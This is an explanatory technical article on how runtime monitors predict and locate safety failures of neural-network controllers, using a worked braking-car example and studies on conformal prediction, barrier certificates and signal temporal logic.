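# Locating predicted safety failures of learned controllers in state, time and input

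## What does it mean to locate a safety failure?

Neural networks can control cars, drones, legged robots and simulated industrial plants. The network receives camera images or sensor readings many times a second and returns actions, such as a steering angle or a brake force. Engineers cannot tell from its weights what it will do in every situation, so they often run a second program alongside it, called a runtime monitor, which raises an alert when the system has broken a safety requirement or seems about to. After an alert, localisation identifies the states, moments, signals or parts of an image associated with the failure, so that an engineer knows where to look.

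Researchers have studied this step far less than the search for failures. In *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) screened the 2,000 most relevant results of a search covering January 2015 to February 2025 and kept 15 papers on locating, explaining or repairing faults in driving systems. They call the field fragmented and propose common terms for it.

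### States, margins and monitors

A learned controller is a neural network that maps observations or states to the actions of a physical or simulated system. The state is the set of variables that, together with the controller, determine what the system does next. For a car approaching a wall two numbers will do, the gap d and the speed v, so the state is x = (d, v). If π stands for the controller and f for the physics, the state one time step later is

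x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k))),

and the sequence x(0), x(1), x(2), … of one run is a trajectory.

The equation describes the closed loop, which consists of the controller and the system it steers. Each action changes the next input, and *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) includes this dependence in its account of how learned components come to violate safety requirements. The dependence also makes failures hard to trace. A controller that brakes late receives different inputs from then on, whereas a network's error on one test photograph does not affect the next photograph. Shaw and colleagues point out that each module in a driving system may run hundreds or thousands of times within a single scenario, and that its outputs keep affecting later sensor readings.

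The unsafe set contains the states that the safety requirement forbids. For the car, these are the states with d ≤ 0. A safety margin is a number that is positive while the requirement holds, shrinks as the system gets closer to breaking it, and is negative once the system has broken it. The gap d can serve as the car's margin, since it reaches zero on contact. In one experiment with *SMARLA* (2023), a monitor for controllers that learn by trial and error, a cart balances a pole and must not pass a boundary 2.4 units from the centre. The cart's remaining distance to that boundary is a safety margin, and the monitor's estimated probability of a violation rises as that distance shrinks.

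A runtime monitor can check the present state or a predicted one. *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (2026) describes a monitor that does both. It treats the system as healthy while the state is inside a set computed beforehand, and flags a failure when the state leaves that set. If the monitor also has the current control input, it can calculate the next state, and it flags an imminent failure if that state will be outside the set.

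### A car that brakes too late

A car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) straight towards a wall 100 m away. Its brakes can slow it at up to 5 m/s². Its learned controller in effect brakes fully once the gap shrinks to 30 m, whatever the speed.

A car braking from speed v at a constant deceleration b stops in v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it travels v²/(2b). For this car that is 400/10 = 40 m. After 3.0 s the car has covered 60 m and is 40 m from the wall. Full braking at that instant would stop it just as it touched the wall, so braking any later ends in a crash. The controller starts braking at 3.5 s, when the car is 30 m from the wall. Braking over that distance reduces the square of the speed by 2 × 5 × 30 = 300, from 400 to 100, so the car hits the wall at 10 m/s. Slowing from 20 m/s to 10 m/s takes 2 s, so the impact is at 5.5 s.

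| Time | Gap | Speed | Deceleration needed to stop in time | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100 m | 20 m/s | 2.0 m/s² | Run begins |
| 3.0 s | 40 m | 20 m/s | 5.0 m/s² | Point of no return |
| 3.5 s | 30 m | 20 m/s | 6.7 m/s² | Controller brakes |
| 4.5 s | 12.5 m | 15 m/s | 9.0 m/s² | Monitor warns |
| 5.5 s | 0 m | 10 m/s | none suffices | Impact |

The monitor predicts the closed loop one second ahead, including the braking, so it warns at 4.5 s. The prediction is correct but too late to prevent the crash, because the brakes are already fully on and stopping in time would take almost twice the braking they can deliver. To leave any time for action, the monitor would have to predict more than 2.5 s ahead.

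### Five answers to "where and when"

Someone who asks where and when this car failed may want to know when it broke the requirement, when the crash became unavoidable, when its behaviour first went wrong, which states lead to a crash, or which inputs led to the controller's action or the warning.

The car broke the requirement at 5.5 s. This violation time is the easiest of the answers to find, since it takes only the trajectory and the requirement, but it is only as sound as the requirement. *Dependability and its Threats* (Avizienis, Laprie and Randell) defines a service failure as the event in which delivered service departs from correct service, and includes the case where the specification described the system's function badly. A rule that only forbids contact would accept a car that stops a centimetre from the wall. If the rule demands 5 m of clearance, the same trajectory breaks it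 at about 5.05 s, and the last chance to comply moves from 3.0 s back to 2.75 s.

The crash became unavoidable at 3.0 s. In robotics, a state from which the robot will hit an obstacle whatever actions it takes is called an inevitable collision state. Fraichard and Asama define the idea for fixed and moving obstacles in *Inevitable collision states*. LaValle describes the set of all such states in *The region of inevitable collision*, and gives the example of a vehicle doing 100 km/h two metres from a large wall. The point of no return is the moment a trajectory enters that region.

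Traffic researchers use similar measures of time. Time to collision, which Hayward introduced in 1972 according to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026), is the time left before impact if everyone moves as predicted. Time to brake is the time left before braking must start. At the beginning of the run, if constant speed is the prediction, the car has a time to collision of 5.0 s and a time to brake of 3.0 s. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines time to brake as minus infinity once braking can no longer prevent the collision. It also defines time to react, the time left until the last moment at which any of several manoeuvres, such as braking or steering, could still prevent the collision. If the car could swerve around the wall, its point of no return might therefore come later. Even when a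 collision is unavoidable, its severity can vary. If the car braked from 3.25 s, it would still hit the wall, but at 7 m/s instead of 10 m/s.

The onset of a failure, the time at which the behaviour first goes wrong, depends on the standard of comparison. A more careful controller might brake at a gap of 50 m and stop 10 m short of the wall. Measured against that controller, the onset is 2.5 s, because the two cars behave identically until then. Measured against a controller that brakes as late as it can while still stopping before the wall, the onset is 3.0 s. Real monitors also depend on the standard chosen. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a humanoid robot that learns normal movement from simulation and detects when real movement departs from it. If its alarm thresholds are set on simulated runs, the monitor registers the constant mismatch between simulator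 and hardware as a departure, whereas thresholds set on a few minutes of the real robot's normal operation treat that mismatch as normal, so that only new disturbances stand out.

Asking which states lead to failure gives an answer that covers more than one run. Braking over 30 m can stop a car only from speeds up to √300, or 17.3 m/s, so with this controller every state with a gap above 30 m and a higher speed leads to a crash. The starting state is one of them. The crash was still easy to avoid at time zero, but this controller was certain not to avoid it. Knowing which states lead to failure can guide changes to the controller. *Failing with Grace* (2021) computed an upper bound on the volume of starting states from which a robot might leave the safe set. Retraining reduced this bound by 84.6%, 54.4% and 30.9% for three neural network controllers. Because it is an upper bound, it may include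 some harmless states.

A failure can also be located in the inputs. Between 3.0 s and 3.5 s the controller kept the brakes off because the gap reading was still above 30 m. An attribution scores how much each input contributed to an output. Here it would assign everything to the gap and nothing to the speed, since the controller's rule ignores speed, even though 30 m is too short because of the speed. The attribution for the warning at 4.5 s is different because the monitor's forecast uses both the gap and the speed.

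### Explaining the warning and explaining the crash

A warning is the output of a program, and one can explain it completely without explaining the crash. At 4.5 s the gap was 12.5 m, the speed was 15 m/s and the deceleration was 5 m/s², and from these the monitor calculated an impact one second later. That explanation leaves out the 30 m rule and the half second between 3.0 s and 3.5 s when the controller should already have been braking.

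False alarms also show that explaining a warning is different from explaining a failure. Suppose a cruder monitor assumes constant speed and warns when the time to collision falls to 2.5 s. It will warn at a gap of 50 m even if the car's controller would brake at 45 m and stop with 5 m to spare. The gap and the speed explain this warning as well as they explain a correct one, even though no failure would occur.

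Real monitors often react to several kinds of evidence. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (2026) distinguishes a breach of a known hardware limit, an unusually large jump between consecutive samples, and disagreement with a learned model of the system's motion. Each supports a different conclusion. A breached limit is a problem with the planned movement itself, while disagreement with a learned model may mean only that the model is poor.

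Munn and colleagues train their monitor separately from the robot's controller. When the monitor raises an alarm, they trace its score back through the preceding observations to find which joints and moments contributed most. The resulting map shows what the monitor scored as abnormal. It may well point to the real problem, but it contains no direct information about why the controller acted as it did, and they acknowledge that it "does not by itself provide a semantic explanation". To get one, they give the map, records of the joint movements and other evidence to a language model, which proposes a type of failure for a human operator to review.

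### Location and cause

Suppose the car's network had trained only on approaches at 17 m/s or less. Braking at 30 m always works at those speeds, so the rule would have looked faultless in training. The cause of the crash would then be the choice of training data, perhaps made months before the run. Alternatively, suppose the controller correctly brakes at 45 m, but a faulty sensor overstates the gap by 15 m. The car again starts braking at a true gap of 30 m and crashes in the same way. Every time in the table is the same in both cases, but the first calls for new training data and the second for a new sensor. To tell them apart, an engineer has to change one thing and see whether the crash still happens.

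*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, treats faults, errors and failures as separate threats to dependability. In common engineering usage, the fault is the underlying defect, the error is the wrong internal state it produces, and the failure is the wrong behaviour visible from outside the system. These can occur in different components and at different times. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle whose perception component feeds a planner, which feeds a tracker. The violation appears in the behaviour of the whole system, which must meet 212 guarantees. Checking each component against its own guarantees traces the violation to perception, which had not detected the cars at time step 1.

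Sometimes the moment when a violation occurs does not explain it. Stratan, Mandrioli and Bianculli (2025) study requirements on program runs written in the language iCFTL. In *Diagnosing Violations of State-based Specifications in iCFTL*, they observe that when a variable takes a forbidden value, the explanation lies in how the program computed that value.

A precise timeline of a crash does not by itself establish the cause, as a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows. An Uber test car under automated control, travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s), struck a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, reconstructed the events from the car's data. Radar first detected her 5.6 s before impact. The software then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement each time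 the class changed, so it could not predict her path correctly. It detected an emergency 1.2 s before impact, delayed its response for one second by design, and sounded an alert 0.2 s before impact.

Whether 1.2 s before impact was already too late to stop depends on how hard the car could brake. The recorded speeds put it roughly 22 m from the point of impact. Stopping would have taken about 27 m at 7 m/s², the most that Uber allowed the software to use, so the software was past its point of no return. At 0.92 g, which local police judged the car capable of on that road, stopping would have taken about 21 m, so the car itself could perhaps still have stopped in time, if one ignores the time that brakes need to build up force. Uber's design also ruled out maximum braking that would only soften a collision, so the software planned a gradual slowdown.

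The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, which predated the trip, as one of the contributing factors.

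## What does a safety alert leave out?

The monitor in the braking example issued a single warning, at 4.5 s. To do so, it had calculated the car's gap and speed throughout the next second, including the time and speed of the impact. But a monitor only has to output a yes or a no to give a warning, so it can discard these details.

*Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) defines predictive monitoring as detecting, while a system runs, that it will violate a requirement. Exact methods are generally too slow for this, so researchers have developed faster monitors that learn from data.

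### From a forecast to an alert

A typical monitor forecasts the system's next states, calculates the safety margin for each constraint at each predicted step, and takes the smallest margin. It raises an alert if that margin is at or below a threshold.

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, built such a monitor for a simulated F1Tenth, a small racing car that steers through hallways using lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. The car must stay more than 0.3 m from eight points that represent the walls. A neural network predicts the car's next five positions from its last five states. If p(j) is the predicted position j steps ahead and w(i) is the i-th wall point, the smallest predicted margin is

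m = min over j = 1, …, 5 and i = 1, …, 8 of [distance from p(j) to w(i) − 0.3].

Engineers often write requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about behaviour over time. In that language, m is the margin of the rule "always keep clear of every wall". The monitor raises an alert when m falls below a threshold C.

### How conformal prediction sets the threshold

If C were zero, a slightly optimistic forecast could miss a crash. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets C from the errors of past forecasts.

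For each of N past runs, an engineer subtracts the smallest margin that actually occurred from the smallest margin predicted. The result, s, is positive if the forecast was too optimistic. The engineer sorts the N values from smallest to largest and uses the k-th as the threshold, where k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, ε is the acceptable error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new run,

Pr(s_new ≤ s_(k)) ≥ 1 − ε.

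With 50 past runs and ε = 10%, k is 46. Suppose the 46th smallest error is 3 m. The monitor then warns whenever it predicts a margin of 3 m or less. If it predicts more than 3 m and its error is at most 3 m, the true margin is positive.

The formula assumes that the past and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. If no two errors are equal, the new error is then equally likely to take any of the 51 ranks, so it is among the lowest 46 with probability 46/51, or 90.2%. This probability is the same even if the forecaster is poor, but a poor forecaster has a higher threshold and produces more false alarms.

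In the braking example, a threshold of 3 m would bring the warning forward from 4.5 s to about 4.2 s, still well after the point of no return at 3.0 s. With a one-second forecast, the monitor would need a threshold of about 20.6 m to warn at 3.0 s. It would then also warn about the careful controller that stops 10 m short of the wall. Raising the threshold can make up for errors in the forecast, but it is a poor substitute for a longer forecast.

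The guarantee limits how often the forecast is too optimistic by more than C, but it does not limit the share of crashes that happen without warning. If 5% of runs end in a crash, a monitor could miss every crash and still satisfy ε = 10%.

Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, avoid this problem by calibrating on unsafe runs alone. They simulate a pilot pushing the rudder one way and then the other on aircraft whose characteristics are uncertain. A run becomes unsafe when sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. They use 50 unsafe runs to set the alert threshold so that at most a fraction ε of unsafe flights has no alert 0.25 s before failure. In simulated tests, the miss rate stayed below ε.

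### When conditions change

Past errors are a poor guide if the system later meets conditions that were absent from the calibration runs. Successive errors within one run are not exchangeable either, because each depends on what came before. Lin and colleagues therefore use adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the error rate as the system runs:

ε(t+1) = ε(t) + γ(ε − e(t)).

Here e(t) is 1 if the latest error exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise. With ε set to 0.1 and γ to 0.005, each excessive error lowers ε(t) by 0.0045, which tends to raise the threshold, and each acceptable error raises ε(t) by 0.0005. The two effects balance when one error in ten is excessive.

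This method requires no assumptions about the data, but it guarantees a limit only on the average share of excessive errors over time. With these settings, that share is at most 0.1 + 21/T over T steps, or 20.5% over 200 steps. The errors may also cluster at the worst moments. Lin and colleagues found that the rate at which the systems met their safety requirement dropped suddenly in places that were hard to navigate, such as sharp corners.

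They also retrained the forecaster with a program that saves the cases with large errors, groups similar ones and trains an additional forecaster for each group. At runtime, the program chooses the forecaster whose training data best match the current situation. The table compares the monitors in two unfamiliar conditions: the F1Tenth with five of its 21 lidar beams missing, and a simulated race car that trained with one other vehicle but now meets up to five. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicts, and precision is the share of its alerts that are correct.

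| Condition | Monitor | Recall | Precision | Warning, in steps (maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing beams | Forecast alone | 0.48 | 1.00 | 2.9 |
| Missing beams | With adaptive threshold | 0.56 | 0.92 | 3.1 |
| Missing beams | With adaptive threshold and retraining | 0.94 | 0.76 | 4.8 |
| More vehicles | Forecast alone | 0.82 | 0.71 | 4.2 |
| More vehicles | With adaptive threshold | 0.97 | 0.54 | 4.9 |
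| More vehicles | With adaptive threshold and retraining | 0.98 | 0.59 | 4.9 |

Retraining produced most of the improvement in recall when beams were missing. With more vehicles, the adaptive threshold alone detected nearly every violation, but almost half of its alerts were false.

### What the minimum discards

The F1Tenth monitor calculates 40 margins and keeps one. The braking example shows what this loses. Suppose the car must also stay 0.5 m from a kerb that is 1.2 m to its side. At 4.5 s, a monitor that forecasts in quarter-second steps would produce this table:

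| Predicted time | Margin to wall | Margin to kerb |
|---|---|---|
| 4.75 s | 8.9 m | 0.7 m |
| 5.00 s | 5.6 m | 0.7 m |
| 5.25 s | 2.7 m | 0.7 m |
| 5.50 s | 0.0 m | 0.7 m |

The minimum is zero. It would also be zero if the car were going to stop well short of the wall but drift too close to the kerb, so the minimum alone doesn't show whether the car needs to brake or steer.

The monitor can avoid this loss with almost no overhead by keeping the row and column where it found the minimum, here 5.50 s and the wall. But the minimum marks the worst moment, which may not be the first violation. If an aircraft leaves its permitted strip at step 3 and strays furthest at step 7, the minimum is at step 7. To report when the violation starts, the monitor must also keep the first step with a negative margin.

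Picking the constraint with the smallest margin can also mislead if the margins have different units. For the cart that balances a pole, Lin and colleagues take the smaller of 12 minus the pole's angle in degrees and 2.4 minus the cart's distance from the centre. If the pole leans 9° while the cart is in the centre, the margins are 3 for the pole and 2.4 for the cart. The cart's margin is smaller, although the pole is much nearer its limit. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 0.25 for the pole and 1 for the cart, so the pole now correctly has the smaller margin.

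Even the complete table does not show what led to the violation. In the F1Tenth experiment, the monitor receives the car's position, speed and heading but no lidar readings, so its 40 margins could identify which wall the car is predicted to hit and when, but not which lidar beams were missing.

Some monitors also take a minimum over possible futures. Cairoli and colleagues describe an exact calculation that returns the smallest margin over all trajectories from the present state. Because this calculation is slow, they train a neural network to reproduce its result directly from the state, so the monitor doesn't need to store a table at runtime.

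### Monitors that never build the table

In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand forecast the safety metric instead of the states. One of their two test systems steers an aircraft along a runway, using a network that takes camera images and estimates the distance to the centreline. The metric is the actual distance minus the 5 m limit, so, unlike a safety margin, it is negative while the aircraft is safe. The forecaster uses the metric's recent values, the network's recent outputs and conditions such as cloud cover and the angle of the sun.

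The forecasting model predicts a probability distribution for each future step, and the monitor uses its unfavourable end as a precaution. The researchers compared four forecasting models on this system and on a lane-keeping car. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network for forecasting time series, predicted imminent violations most accurately.

This design keeps the time of the predicted violation but not the aircraft's predicted speed or heading. The precaution also makes the reported time earlier. If the braking car's most likely impact is at 5.5 s but a pessimistic forecast puts it at 5.2 s, the monitor will report 5.2 s.

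*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) compares two ways to predict whether a controller that acts on camera images will stay safe. One estimates the probability of staying safe directly from recent images. The other first forecasts future images, or compressed versions of them, and then judges whether they are safe. The second performed better over long horizons, so keeping a forecast that engineers can inspect need not reduce accuracy. But errors accumulate along the forecast, so its later images may not reliably show where the failure will happen.

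*SMARLA* compresses a run much further. It monitors controllers trained by Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward, or Q-value, of each action available in a state. The monitor divides each Q-value by a chosen width and rounds up, so with a width of 5, values of 11 and 14 both become 3. It treats states as identical if all their rounded values agree. For the cart and pole, this reduced 424,962 states to 1,659 abstract ones. The monitor lists the abstract states the run has visited so far. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, converts this list into a probability of violation.

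Its developers tested it on the cart and pole, a car climbing out of a valley and a car on a simulated highway. They report that it predicts failures accurately about halfway through a run, with few false alarms. But it keeps little information for locating the failure. States that differ in position and speed can share the same rounded Q-values, and two runs that visit the same abstract states in opposite orders produce the same list. The developers acknowledge that the order is lost, and their results suggest that this does little harm to prediction, but someone looking for the start of a failure needs the order. An engineer could record which abstract state was new when the probability rose, but would then have to find the actual states it represents.

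The monitor also calculates a confidence interval around its probability, and its developers use the upper end to get earlier warnings. The interval depends on how much the trees disagree and how many there are. Adding trees therefore narrows it even if their predictions are wrong, whereas a conformal threshold depends on observed errors.

Similarly, a single anomaly score doesn't show which sensor channel is anomalous unless the monitor also keeps a score for each channel. The flight-test monitor of Feldman and colleagues forecasts six quantities, including roll rate and sideways acceleration, and compares them with the nearest safe and unsafe examples from simulation. The pilot sees only a number between 0 and 1 and an alert. Keeping the nearest unsafe example would at least show which simulated failure the flight resembles.

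### When a stop is enough

If a system can stop safely, whoever stops it may not need to know where the failure lies. Cairoli and colleagues list switching to a failsafe mode as one use of a prediction. In the flight tests, the pilot abandons the manoeuvre, and 0.25 s would be too short for the pilot to read a diagnosis.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a stop can achieve by itself. Its monitor checks a barrier certificate and does not forecast. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. If B meets these conditions, the probability that a run starting at x(0) ever becomes unsafe is at most B(x(0)), so a starting value of 0.05 would limit the risk to 5%. But if a network has learned B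 from data, the last condition may fail in use.

To test that condition, the monitor starts with M = 1 and updates it after each step:

M(t+1) = M(t) × [1 + λ(t)(B(x(t+1)) − B(x(t)))].

The weight λ(t) depends only on earlier changes in B and lies between zero and an upper limit that keeps M from becoming negative. If the certificate is valid, M does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.1, an alert at M = 10 therefore gives a false alarm in at most 10% of runs, however long they last. With the largest permitted weights, M equals B divided by its starting value, so M would reach 10 if B rose from 0.02 to 0.2.

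Such an alert is evidence against the certificate, but the system itself may still be safe. In one simulated system with an added disturbance, 47.27% of a million runs raised an alert and none became unsafe. Retraining B removed the alerts.

The researchers then tested a simulated robot arm. Its controller, π0.5, is a pre-trained network that converts camera images and written instructions into movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. The researchers introduced six faults, such as rotating its movement commands by 90° or pushing the hand with a force of 25 N, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a set workspace. At an alert, the arm stopped and locked its joints. These are the results for 180 faulty runs:

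| | No stop | Stop at alert | After updating the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the workspace | 83 (46.11%) | 19 (10.56%) | 1 (0.56%) |
| Completed the task | 12 (6.67%) | 10 (5.56%) | 101 (56.11%) |

The stop prevented 64 of the 83 unsafe outcomes without any information about the fault. Most of the remaining 19 probably happened too fast for the monitor. Under some faults, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps (less than two seconds), before the monitor had gathered enough evidence.

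Stopping the robot after an alert prevented only two tasks from being completed, but the faulty robot rarely completed a task anyway. Of the 137 runs that raised an alert, at least 54 would have stayed inside the workspace without a stop. Such stops would prevent more completions on a healthy robot, which completed 26 of 30 runs. None of those 30 runs raised an alert, but a sample this small cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. The guaranteed limit on false alarms is higher still, because the researchers lowered the alert threshold early in each run to catch failures sooner, which raised the limit from 10% to about 27%.

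The alert therefore did much to prevent harm but did not restore the robot's ability to work. The alert was the same whether the commands were rotated or something was pushing the hand, and the fault remained after the robot stopped. Task completion rose to 56.11% only after Cao and colleagues used recorded runs to recalculate how commands became movements and corrected the controller's commands accordingly. They did not need to identify the fault, but they did assume that it lay between the command and the movement, so a faulty camera would have needed a different repair.

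## Which moments in a run break the requirement?

If the rule is "always keep clear of every wall", the steps with a negative margin break it. For other requirements, the moments responsible are harder to identify. For example, a car might have to start braking within half a second of the gap falling below 50 m. This rule involves two signals and a deadline, so no single reading can break it. To find the moments responsible, an engineer first has to state exactly what the rule requires at each moment, usually in signal temporal logic (STL).

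### Signal temporal logic

An STL rule is built from conditions on the signals at one moment, each written as f(x(t)) > 0. For example, "the gap is above 50 m" becomes d(t) − 50 > 0. The words "not", "and" and "or" combine conditions, and two operators specify when they must hold. "Always[a, b] φ" means that φ holds at every moment from a to b seconds from now, and "eventually[a, b] φ" means that φ holds at one or more moments in that interval.

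The safety margin of an STL rule is called its robustness. One calculates it from the innermost conditions outwards:

| Rule | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) > 0 | f(x(t)) |
| not φ | minus the robustness of φ at t |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two robustness values at t |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two robustness values at t |
| always[a, b] φ | the smallest robustness of φ from t + a to t + b |
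| eventually[a, b] φ | the largest robustness of φ from t + a to t + b |

"Always" takes the smallest value because a single bad moment breaks it, and "eventually" takes the largest because a single good moment satisfies it.

The braking rule becomes

always (gap > 50 or eventually[0, 0.5] deceleration > 1).

In the braking example, the gap falls below 50 m at 2.5 s and the brakes come on at 3.5 s. At 2.75 s the gap is 45 m, so the gap condition has a robustness of −5. The deceleration stays at zero for the next half second, so the "eventually" part has a robustness of −1. "Or" takes the larger value, −1, so the rule fails at that moment. At 3.25 s the gap condition has a robustness of −15, but the car reaches 5 m/s² within the next half second, so the rule has a robustness of 4 and holds.

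### Why an ordinary monitor hides later violations

While the system is running, a monitor has only the trajectory so far. A standard online monitor therefore calculates the highest and lowest robustness that any continuation could produce. It reports a violation once the highest is negative and satisfaction once the lowest is positive, and until then its verdict is "unknown". New data can only rule out continuations, so the highest possible value never rises.

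Suppose a vehicle's speed must always be at most 10, and its speeds over five steps are 8, 12, 9, 13 and 9:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8 | 12 | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| Margin at this step | 2 | −2 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| Highest robustness still possible | 2 | −2 | −2 | −3 | −3 |

The verdict is "violated" from the second step onwards, although only the second and fourth steps break the rule. The fourth step lowers the number from −2 to −3, but if the speed there had been 11, the number would have stayed at −2.

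*Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem masking. It matters when a system keeps running after its first violation, or when a driver needs to know whether the speed is returning to normal. Earlier researchers restarted the monitor after each violation, which reveals later violations but still hides how severe each one is from moment to moment.

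### When a moment counts as a cause

Zhang and colleagues collect the conditions and moments that account for a violation into a set called the violation epoch. Their monitor checks whether the present moment belongs to that set, and a second version measures how far the moment is from belonging to it. In the table, c is this distance and u is the highest robustness still possible.

| Rule | The present moment is a cause of violation if | Distance c |
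|---|---|---|
| f(x) > 0, due at time s | s is now and the condition fails | f(x(s)) if s is now, otherwise the largest possible value |
| φ and ψ | it is a cause for φ or for ψ | min(c(φ), c(ψ)) |
| φ or ψ | both parts have failed, and it is a cause for one of them | min(max(c(φ), u(ψ)), max(u(φ), c(ψ))) |
| always φ | it is a cause for φ at some moment in the time window | smallest c(φ) in the window |
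| eventually φ | φ has failed throughout the window, and it is a cause for φ at some moment in it | smallest value of max(c(φ), u(eventually φ)) in the window |

For the five speeds, the distances are 2, −2, 1, −3 and 1. They are negative at exactly the two steps that break the rule, the second and the fourth, and the fourth breaks it by more. The smallest distance so far always equals the standard monitor's highest possible robustness, so using the distances loses no information.

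When a requirement uses "eventually", a whole interval can be responsible for the failure. The braking rule fails at every moment between 2.5 s and 3.0 s, because the car does not brake within half a second of any of them. Each failure depends on the gap at that moment and the deceleration over the following half second, so the epoch contains the gap from 2.5 s to 3.0 s and the deceleration from 2.5 s to 3.5 s. Singling out one instant would be arbitrary, since braking at any time up to 3.0 s would have satisfied the rule.

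The monitor's labels during the run cover less than the full interval. At 2.75 s the car could still have braked in time, so the monitor labels that moment irrelevant. It labels moments as causes only from about 3.0 s, when the deadline has passed, until the brakes come on at 3.5 s. An engineer who wants the full interval needs to look at the epoch instead of the labels.

### What the monitors showed and cost

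Zhang and colleagues tested their monitors on two simulated systems, a Toyota model of engine fuel control and an automatic transmission. They used four rules and ten random input signals for each. In one fuel-control run, the ratio of air to fuel strayed too far from its target just after time 15, recovered at about 17 and then broke the rule four more times. The standard monitor reported only the first violation. The monitor with restarts found all of them but gave each the same severity, about −0.4. The distance-based monitor found them all and tracked the changes in severity.

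The table gives the average monitoring time per run in milliseconds. A whole run, including the simulation, took about one second.

| Rule | Standard | With restarts | Cause labels | Distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel ratio error always below 0.1 | 14.6 | 8.8 | 36.9 | 15.1 |
| No large error lasts longer than 1.5 time units | 26.8 | 20.2 | 50.4 | 27.4 |
| Every large error ends within 2 time units | 42.0 | 45.5 | 48.4 | 81.0 |
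| At high speed, engine revs drop within 3 time units | 16.7 | 24.0 | 96.1 | 31.2 |

Calculating distances took at most about twice as long as standard monitoring. Cause labels usually took longer because the monitor has to collect the epoch. In one transmission run, they took 253.4 ms, compared with 16.7 ms for the standard monitor. Because the epoch identifies the responsible interval, a practical compromise would be to calculate distances during the run and collect the epoch only after a violation.

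The monitors need only the output signals, so they would work the same way for a learned controller. The experiments compare what the monitors report and how long they take, but do not show whether the extra detail helps engineers find faults.

### Diagnosing a recorded run

An epoch can become long and hard to read when a rule has many parts. *Trace Diagnostics for Signal-based Temporal Properties* (Boufaied, Menghi and colleagues, 2022) takes a different approach for recorded runs. The study's industrial partner builds satellites, and its 361 recordings average 438,224 records each, far too many to inspect by hand.

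Their tool uses a language with ready-made patterns such as "spike", "oscillation", "rises" and "overshoots" instead of STL. They catalogued 34 violation causes for these patterns. Each cause describes one way a signal can fail to fit a pattern, and is paired with a diagnosis that gives times and usually signal values. The tool splits a violated requirement into its parts and finds the parts that the recording violates. For each of these, it checks the possible causes in a fixed order and returns the diagnosis for the first one that applies.

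Under one satellite requirement, an angle must show at least one spike smaller than 90° and shorter than 0.5 s. An example recording has two spikes, one of about 150° lasting 1.8 s and one of about 200° lasting 4.2 s. The tool reports that both spikes are too large and returns the one closest to the limit, with its size and its interval, 0 to 1.8 s. No particular moment broke the requirement, because it failed when no qualifying spike occurred, but the engineer can start by inspecting the spike that came closest.

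Because the tool stops at the first cause, it misses any others. Both spikes are also too long, but the diagnosis includes only their size, so an engineer who corrected only the size would find the requirement still broken. Similarly, for a simple limit on a signal, the tool returns only the first moment when the signal exceeds it. For the speeds 8, 12, 9, 13 and 9, it would report the 12 and leave out the 13.

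Boufaied and colleagues used Z3, an automated theorem prover, to check that whenever one of their causes applies, the recording violates the pattern. But the catalogue of causes is incomplete, so a violation may match none of them and receive no diagnosis. The researchers spent 20 hours compiling it with the satellite company's engineers, and other industries may need to add their own entries. They also say the method would not work for STL, which lets users combine operators much more freely.

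On the satellite data, the tool finished within one minute for 83.66% of the combinations of recording and requirement. It returned a diagnosis in 99.84% of those cases, or about 83.5% of all combinations. On a smaller set of recordings from the fuel-control model, it returned a diagnosis every time. These figures don't measure how often a diagnosis would lead engineers to the fault.

### When part of the run is a forecast

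A monitor can also add a forecast to the recording and evaluate the rule on both together. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier monitor by Qin and Deshmukh that forecasts signals and calculates probabilistic bounds on whether the rule will hold.

In the braking example, a one-second forecast made at about 2.0 s would show the gap falling below 50 m at 2.5 s and no braking by 3.0 s, so the monitor could warn a second before the point of no return. With the same forecast but a rule that only forbids contact, it warned at 4.5 s. A rule about what the car must do before contact can therefore gain more warning time than a better forecast.

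Such a rule can also flag harmless moments. At 10 m/s the car needs only 10 m to stop, so starting to brake at 30 m, as it does, is safe. But it still violates the braking rule, because it starts braking two seconds after the gap falls below 50 m.

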